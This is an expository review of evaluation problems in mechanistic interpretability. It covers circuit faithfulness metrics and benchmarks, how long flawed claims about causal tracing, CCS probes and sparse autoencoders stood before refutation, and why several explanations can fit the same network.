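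*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), examines how much that figure depends on the details of the test. To ablate everything outside the circuit, the evaluator must decide what to put in place of the removed activations, for instance zeros, an average, or the values from another prompt (often called resampling). The evaluator must also decide whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections, and whether to do so at every word. Miller and colleagues list six such choices. No two of the seven earlier studies they looked at had made all six in the same way.

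They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components. Ablating at every word also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. The test that best matched the original hypothesis, which was about particular connections at particular words, gave a median score well over 100%.

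The score also depends on whether the averaging or the division is done first. Suppose the network favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 0.3. Averaging the differences first gives 3.3 ÷ 4.1, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. These numbers are invented, but Miller and colleagues found that the second procedure gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the network barely preferred either name and the divisor was close to zero. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because large overshoots on some prompts balance failures on others.

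Miller and colleagues argue that no ablation is simply the correct one, because the choice partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences removes what varies between the sentences, such as the names, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next, whereas replacing them with zeros removes both. A circuit tested with zeros therefore has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while one tested with averages only has to pick between the names.

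Miller and colleagues found the same problem in a tiny transformer whose mechanism they knew, because software had computed its weights from a written program. The program reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy from another input, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the information and makes the output wrong. Earlier researchers had included the connection in their answer key but tested search methods that used resampling, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the type of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

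### Ranking methods on MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) responded to the lack of standards with *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes many of these choices. It pairs each test prompt with a predetermined alternative prompt that supplies the replacement activations. It compares methods for finding circuits on the same tasks, including the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Meta's Llama-3.1 8B.

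Their definition of faithfulness also subtracts what remains when the entire network is ablated:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole network) − m(nothing)),

where m is the difference between two logits. If the network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated network 1, then f is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, where the older formula gives 75%.

MIB scores methods rather than single circuits. Each method proposes circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots f against size. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the network in either direction, so exceeding 1 counts as an error. Mueller and colleagues regard both as legitimate goals. The distance measure suits someone who wants the model's full algorithm, including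 the parts that make it worse at the task.

This is enough to rank methods and to tell the good ones from chance. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits had a distance of 0.75, and the best method's circuits had a distance of 0.02. But nobody knows the best distance a method could achieve on a realistic network, and the distance doesn't show whether a method has found the connections the network uses. To measure that, Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model to contain a known circuit for the task. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a true connection above a false one, where guessing would give about 0.5.

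| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random importance scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimating the effect of patching from gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same estimate, but with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Tracing information flow without interventions | 0.42 | 0.71 |

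The method with the smallest distance in GPT-2 small did worse than random at recovering the known circuit. The distance and recovery columns come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, and Mueller and colleagues ran the slow connection-by-connection method on fewer examples. But the distances were a poor guide to the recovery scores. The gradient estimate with average activations did much worse than the first method on distance and slightly better on recovery. Mueller and colleagues expected methods to score better when they used the same kind of replacement as the evaluation, so part of a good distance score comes from matching the test.

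MIB also has a track for claims about where a model stores a particular intermediate result. A researcher might propose that a model adding 17 and 25 stores the carried 1 in certain activations. The evaluator replaces those activations with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the proposal is right, the answer should drop from 42 to 32. The methods did poorly on this task, with results at chance in Gemma-2, a model from Google, and only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. The models may not use a carried 1 at all, or they may store it in a form that the methods can't find. The benchmark score can't distinguish these possibilities. (Features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into simpler parts, did no better across the track than the raw activations.)

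### When the worse circuit scores higher

Using the same test for every circuit makes scores comparable, but the better circuit may still score lower. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the network, and computed two numbers for each circuit.

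Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the circuit and the intact network give to every possible answer:

F = −(average over prompts of KL(network's probabilities ‖ circuit's probabilities)).

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and all others score below it. Q measures behaviour as the share of prompts in a separate set on which the circuit's top answer matches the network's, even when the network is wrong. For a task about completing a range of years, Q counts whether the second year is later than the first. Q was always measured with resampling, while F could use resampling, averages or zeros. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher Q has the lower F.

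To keep the circuit search from affecting the results, the researchers started with known or published circuits and replaced some of the components, from a single one up to 75%, with components from outside the circuit. Four tasks used circuits that earlier studies had found in trained language models, and ten used small networks built to contain a known mechanism. With resampling, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of edited circuit pairs in the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% in the other ten.

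Zeros were often much worse than averages. On the task about years, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in those pairs the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. In one network with a known mechanism, F misranked 129 of 180 comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points. On the Mary-and-John task, however, averages did worse, misranking 33.9% of the comparisons with the published circuit, against 3.9% for zeros.

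With resampling, F also misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the circuit pairs produced by each of four automatic search methods on the four language-model tasks. Geng and colleagues conclude that better searching can't solve the problem alone, since researchers may discard the better circuit because of its score even when a method finds it. Two alternative scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs from these searches, and in some cases all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

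Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive signals from components outside it. When an evaluator replaces those signals, the remaining components get inputs that would never occur in normal use, so they compute something different. A circuit may then score well because it is robust to the replacements, even if another circuit reproduces the network's ordinary behaviour better. Using activations from real prompts as the replacements doesn't avoid this, because a signal that is normal for one sentence can be wrong for another.

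To test the explanation, they picked 100 misranked pairs where the gap in Q was at least half a point and the error persisted on new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged and restored the original signals on random selections of the connections outside them, trying up to 50 selections per pair. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and the new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

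This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they explain most misrankings, since 50 attempts give each pair many chances to flip. It would help to know how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself.

It is also unclear whether Q should be the standard. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, while circuit A gives them 90% and 10%, and circuit B gives them 49% and 51%. Circuit A has the same top answer as the network, so it does better on Q. But B's probabilities are much closer to the network's, with a divergence of about 0.001 against 0.49 for A, so A isn't obviously the better account of the network. Geng and colleagues recognise that small differences near a tie can flip an answer. With resampling,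 the typical loss was small, with a median of one percentage point in the language-model tasks, although 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits lost at least five points.

The larger losses came with averages and zeros, where F and Q use different replacements. Miller and colleagues would say the circuit then has a different task under each measure, so some disagreement is expected. The resampling results are therefore the cleaner evidence against the score, and they show a milder problem than the most striking figures do. Q also can't identify the true mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because a circuit can produce the same answers as the network in a different way.

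### Rejecting an explanation and confirming one

Adebayo and colleagues claimed only that their test could rule methods out. If a map doesn't change when the network does, they wrote, "we can safely reject the method" for any purpose that depends on the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

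A method can pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, it could add up all the network's weights, use the total to start a random number generator, and print the resulting noise as a map. Changing the weights would then give a completely different map, so the method would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier with built-in maps, reports that the maps changed a lot after the weights were scrambled and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

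A failure is strong evidence that a method ignores the network, because methods that ignore it nearly always fail and methods that use it rarely do. A pass is weak evidence that a particular map is correct, because correct and incorrect maps both pass if they depend on the weights. A pass on the espresso images was more informative because the method also had to highlight the right object.

A low faithfulness score should count against the claim that a circuit's components are enough to do the task, but a defender can reply that the ablation destroyed something the circuit was never meant to include. A high score shows that the components can produce the behaviour when the network's other signals are replaced, but several different circuits may do that. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a claim useful for debugging needs predictable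 effects under intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current interpretations lack these.

Researchers could include the test criteria in the claim itself. For example, they might say that these 26 heads preserve at least 80% of the preference for the right name on nine prompts out of ten when all other heads are set to their average over sentences with three names. Anyone could check that claim, and it would probably be false, since Miller and colleagues found that scores vary widely between prompts. Even if it were true, it would describe GPT-2 small with most of its heads held at an average, and researchers would need a separate argument that the intact model works the same way.

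## How long errors stood in the two kinds of field

If a wrong claim about a network's mechanism can score well on every available measure, it should take longer to correct than a wrong claim about accuracy under attack. One way to test this is to count the months from a claim's publication to its first serious refutation. The image defences of 2018 and the early saliency methods provide two sets of dates. Three more cases come from research on language models, and these need a full account because critics usually refuted a narrower claim than the one people remember.

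### Where a model keeps a fact

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward module (often called an MLP), which processes each token separately. In February 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out which of these modules a model uses to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model answers "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle" usually spoils the answer. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single activation from the first. The score for that activation is

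tracing effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward modules in the middle layers mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules store facts, and tested the idea by rewriting one module's weights so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, their editing method, ROME, got the model to produce the new fact 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, reached 99.6%, so Meng and colleagues put more weight on whether an edit carried over to other phrasings without changing unrelated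 facts.

Eleven months later, in January 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether edits worked better where tracing located a fact than elsewhere. Without that comparison, a successful edit at the traced location does not show that tracing was right. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. For each fact, they recorded the tracing effect at a layer and how well a ROME edit at the same layer worked. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

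ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, its usual target, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers people normally edit, but editing the usual layers still changed them. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

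That last comparison is a little unfair to tracing. When nearly every edit works, little variation is left to explain, and most of the 94.7% presumably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was left for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

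So tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Hase and colleagues think it shows which activations carry a fact during a run, which is a different question, and they don't conclude that it is wrong about where the information is. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle modules could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed at several layers. Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing across layers, but they used averages over many facts. The mismatch appeared only when Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact.

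Papers continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit after the refutation. A year later, *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) used tracing results to choose the fifth layer for its edits. In October 2024, 21 months after the refutation, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used the same reasoning, reporting tracing as grounds for editing the first layer of a model. A bad choice would have mattered little there because the model had only two layers.

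### A probe for what a model knows

Language models sometimes output false statements even though their activations contain the right answer. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method for reading the answer from the activations without using labels for which answers are true (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*). Such a method would be useful for questions that people can't answer themselves.

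Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". After removing the average difference between the two endings, it trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

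loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth would behave like this.

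Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one of the two options. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt to mislead the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

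The ground truth in these experiments was the correct answer to each question. Nobody had an independent record of what the models knew, so a probe that matches the correct answers may be detecting the model's knowledge or something else that happens to coincide with those answers on these questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied a year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, with a proof and experiments. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. A probe for letter counts therefore satisfies the training objective just as well as a probe for truth does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof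 doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe.

One experiment used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive, with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", added to the end of each. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the CCS probes' accuracy at judging the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then predicted Alice's answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics.

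Even here the experimenters could not say exactly what the probes had found. They note that a probe seeming to track Alice's opinion may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. But the output of a probe for the model's knowledge should not depend on a random "Banana", and they knew for certain which prompts contained the word. Probes trained on the correct answers worked well in all the experiments.

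The claim stood for somewhere between three months and a year, depending on which criticism counts as the first serious one. Farquhar and colleagues list several earlier critics. Huben suggested in the same month as the original paper that a model able to play roles might contain many truth-like features. In March 2023, Roger built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. In May, Emmons pointed out that in the original paper's results, a standard statistical method that ignores consistency did 97–98% as well as CCS. By July, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

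Later researchers accepted the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), published seven months after the refutation, tries to repair the method to address the problem that the most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Researchers still dispute whether a repair can work. Burns had suggested elsewhere that there would be only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of all sorts of people.

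### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where the d's are the directions and nearly all of the z's are zero for any given input. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and usually have a language model label it by looking at texts where its z is high. A September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues reported that the features were highly interpretable, and in 2024 Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They also used the features for steering, which means setting a feature's activation by hand to change what the model writes.

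No one has a list of the true features, so early evaluations relied on proxies. In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering, both of which could be scored. For detection, a language model wrote passages that did or didn't involve a given concept, so the label of every passage was known. Some negative passages used a related word in a different sense, to make the task harder. For steering, another model rated the output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. A zero on any one made the total zero. *AxBench* used 500 concepts for each of four places in two of Google's Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, which should if anything have favoured SAEs.

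| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with its machine-written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |

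The comparison with the word counter is the most embarrassing, because the word counter never looks inside the model. It may have had an advantage, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because passages written by a language model contain statistical quirks that it can exploit. The last row matters more for interpreting the result. When Wu and colleagues used labelled passages to choose the feature, the SAEs detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. Many of the dictionaries evidently contained a suitable direction, but the label was attached to the wrong one. Choosing the feature this way did not improve steering.

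Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite both as reasons for doubting that SAEs find meaningful features, then examine why the usual proxies had not revealed the problem. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. If a largely random dictionary scores nearly as well, a high score is poor evidence that training found the right dictionary.

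In May 2026, 16 months after AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reopened the argument about steering. It labelled features by matching them to the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, features that matched a tag well steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is loose. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, and took LoRA's score from the earlier paper instead of running it on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than in AxBench, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are simpler, so LoRA might have too.

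### The intervals side by side

| Claim | Published | First serious refutation | Interval | What settled it, or didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven image defences at ICLR 2018 | 2018 | February 2018 | Within the year | Altered images that fooled the classifiers |
| Thirteen later defences, all but one for images | 2018–2020 | February 2020 | Up to two years | Altered inputs that got past the defences |
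| Guided backpropagation explains what an image classifier learned | 2014 | 2018 | About four years | Scrambling the weights; partly reopened in 2021 |
| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months | Edit success fact by fact; some later papers carried on |
| CCS finds what a model knows | December 2022 | December 2023, or as early as March | 3 to 12 months | A proof, and distracting words added on purpose |
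| SAE features are useful for detection and steering | September 2023 | January 2025 | 16 months | Labelled passages and simple baselines; partly reopened in 2026 |

Based on these dates, the lack of ground truth doesn't seem to have delayed the first refutation by much. Guided backpropagation lasted longest, but the three language-model claims met serious criticism about as quickly as the image defences did. The SAE interval is measured from the claim that features are interpretable, and would shrink to about a year at most if it were measured from the 2024 steering results.

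The two kinds of field differed more in what happened after an error was found. When an altered image fools a classifier within the stated limit, the classifier's designers have little to dispute. In each of the interpretability cases, part of the claim remained open. Tracing might still show where information is, a better version of CCS might still find knowledge, and better labels did improve the results for SAEs. A fair version of the original claim is that missing ground truth makes refutations less final. The evidence that it also delays them is weak.

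All three language-model refutations depended on checking a claim against a known answer. Hase and colleagues could see whether an edited model gave the new answer, Farquhar and colleagues knew which prompts ended in "Banana", and Wu and colleagues knew which passages involved the concept. None of these facts is the true mechanism, but the claim being tested should have predicted each one correctly. Much of the remaining evidence came from comparisons with simple baselines. Averaging activations and counting words were not new methods, and Burns and colleagues had themselves reported the statistical method that nearly matched CCS.

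This makes the delays look avoidable. Anyone could have added "Banana" to a prompt in December 2022, but there was no agreed test that a probe for knowledge had to pass before people believed it. In image robustness, by contrast, a defence presented without an attack would look unfinished.

### Other explanations

How quickly a field corrects its errors could depend more on the number of researchers than on the kind of measure, in which case a small field would be slow whatever it measured. None of these papers reports how many people worked on each question, but the amount of attention SAEs received probably explains part of their case. Korznikov and colleagues list ten critical papers on SAEs, all dated 2025, when the method was already popular enough to be worth criticising.

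Released code may explain little of the difference, because it was available in both kinds of field. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had code that was public or available on request, and Athalye and colleagues published their own versions of the defences along with the attacks. Meng and colleagues and Burns and colleagues also released their code. Lack of access to trained SAEs may account for some of the 16 months. AxBench relied on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in August 2024, and appeared five months later.

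The effect of rewards is harder to separate from the effect of the measure. Papers that break defences are a recognised genre in machine-learning security, and Athalye and colleagues published theirs at a leading conference. Two of the earliest criticisms of CCS were posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, where they probably earned their authors less credit and reached fewer people. But breaking a defence earns credit partly because reviewers can tell at once whether the attack worked. If so, rewards are part of how a crisp measure speeds up correction, rather than a competing cause.

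A precise measure doesn't stop people from publishing errors. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a broken evaluation, such as an attack that succeeds no more often when it is allowed to change the image more. Even so, reviewers later accepted thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, using attacks that were consistently simpler than the designers' own. The measure seems to have helped the people who refuted these claims much more than the people who made or reviewed them.

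The most serious problem with the table is the choice of cases, because an interval has an end date only if somebody refuted the claim. Suppose two fields each publish ten false claims. In one field, critics refute all ten after a year. In the other, they refute two after a year, and the other eight stand indefinitely. The refuted claims lasted an average of one year in both fields, so comparing only those would suggest that errors are corrected equally fast in both. Uncaught errors are likely to be more common where there is no known answer, so the table may well understate the effect of missing ground truth. Famous claims also attract critics sooner than obscure ones.

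None of the papers discussed here measures correction times across a whole field, so the comparison rests on a few well-known cases. Athalye and colleagues came closest to a fair sample because they tested every eligible defence at one conference, which let them report their result as a proportion, seven out of nine. Someone could similarly retest every circuit or feature claim from a single conference and record how long the wrong ones had stood. But they would first have to decide which claims were wrong, and most of the claims have no known answer to check against.

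## When several explanations fit the same network

Two explanations of the same network can contradict each other even though both appear valid. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the same model on the same mathematical task, but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with this case because researchers had no agreed way to choose between the two. The case raises doubts about whether a network has a single right explanation. Calling an explanation wrong seems to imply that there is a right one, and researchers often write as if there were exactly one when they speak of discovering "the circuit" for a task.

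When groups explain the same network differently, one of them may have made a mistake. The other possibility is non-identifiability, where several explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Collecting more evidence of the same kind then doesn't help, because each new result fits every explanation.

### Two ways for explanations to tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first posted in December 2025, separates two sources of non-identifiability. One is underspecification, where the data leave too many explanations open. It mainly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, which fit a pattern to a network's outputs or activations. Farquhar and colleagues' letter-counting probe, which tied with a probe for truth, is a clear example. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting how complicated a probe can be.

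Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which start copying names when the usual heads are removed, are close to a real example. Allowing fewer explanations does little good here because the alternatives are all in the network, so researchers need to run different experiments on it.

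*The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a tiny network that copies its single input, either 0 or 1, into two components, A and B. The output is the larger of the two copies, so it always equals the input. If a researcher removes either component by setting it to 0, the other still gives the right output every time. The circuit containing only A, the circuit containing only B, and the circuit containing both therefore all have perfect faithfulness.

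A researcher who prefers small circuits will discard the one with two components, which leaves a tie between the two smaller ones. No other preference for neatness can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats components alike must score the two smaller circuits equally.

Setting the components by hand does distinguish between the circuits. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit predicts that changing a component it leaves out will not affect the output.

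| Input | Intervention | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components gets every row right, so by preferring small circuits we had rejected the best explanation. We could easily discover this because we knew about both copies in advance. In a large network, a spare pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

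### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often several explanations fit the same network by listing every explanation of networks small enough to search. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to label the neurons in those subnetworks with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched their activations. They found 45,543 consistent labellings, an average of 535.8 per subnetwork.

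They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both matched perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

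The totals exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit. One neuron in this circuit receives two signals, which mean "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1". In some labellings the neuron is on when either signal is on, and in others it copies the first signal. These descriptions differ only if the second signal is on and the first is off, which never happens because the first signal is always on when neither input is 1.

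Under other labellings, the same neuron detects XOR. Its activation is low when both inputs are 1, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is, so the label depends on whether the middle level counts as on or off. This difference is more substantial, but it comes from dividing a continuous quantity into two categories. The clearest conflicts are between the 85 circuits, which use different parts of the network, and between the two algorithms, which take different steps.

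It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least as many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, which they couldn't check. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. One of their results gives some reason for hope, since networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. Language models do many things at once and may also have less room for spare mechanisms, but that is a large extrapolation from a few logic gates.

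### The dead salmon

The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which tests many small brain regions separately, found some that seemed to respond. If it tests 10,000 regions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will seem to respond even in a dead fish (these numbers are invented). Correcting for the number of tests solves the problem.

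In interpretability, the equivalent is to run a method on a network that contains no relevant mechanism, usually because its weights are random, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test, in which researchers run the whole method on many random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (number of random networks + 1).

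With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and 0.10 if nine do.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe with labelled examples can learn which patterns indicate a positive review.

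Other findings passed the test, including the report that language models represent where places are. A probe on Pythia-160M could predict latitude and longitude from place names. The model's word embeddings, the numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the random versions, so the trained layers contributed to the result, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

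A random network is a useful baseline, but it can't help us choose between two explanations that both beat it. Few random networks would reproduce their input perfectly, so both one-part circuits in the two-copy network would look highly significant. *The Dead Salmons* therefore treats the test as a low bar.

### Explanations as stand-ins

Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers stated questions in place of the network. Researchers should specify which questions matter and how much, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure error. The score of an explanation e is then

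L(e) = average over questions q of error(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

and the best explanation has the lowest score. Circuit faithfulness is a special case where the explanations are circuits and the question is what the network outputs.

In the two-copy network, three circuits have L = 0 if the questions cover only ordinary outputs. If the questions also cover what happens when someone sets A or B, only the circuit with both components has L = 0. Whether there is a unique best explanation therefore depends on the questions as well as the network. If explanations still tie, researchers should report all of them, for example by saying that either copy is sufficient, instead of only the one their search found.

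Researchers may choose questions that favour the explanation they already like. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that the framework doesn't prevent this and asks only that they disclose their choice. Disclosure would help a little, because a reader who knows that someone considered only two algorithms will be less impressed that one of them fits.

### Realists and pragmatists

Realists hold that a network has an algorithm for researchers to discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think that a network that generalises has learned some internal structure, and that there is exactly one ideal account of its behaviour in terms of that structure, which they call the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful in their sense if its intermediate steps match the network's activations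 at every layer, which is much more demanding than matching the final output.

The no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science holds that scientific theories are probably close to the truth, because their accurate new predictions would otherwise be a miracle. By the same reasoning, an explanation that predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and the effects of intervening on them, probably didn't succeed by luck.

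This seems a good reason to think that a successful explanation has got something right, but a weaker reason to think there is only one correct explanation. The argument works only if false explanations rarely succeed, and in the XOR network two different algorithms passed the same intervention test perfectly. If only one can be the ur-explanation, at least one of them passed without being true. A realist could reply that the test was too easy. That may be right, but then passing it wasn't much evidence for either algorithm.

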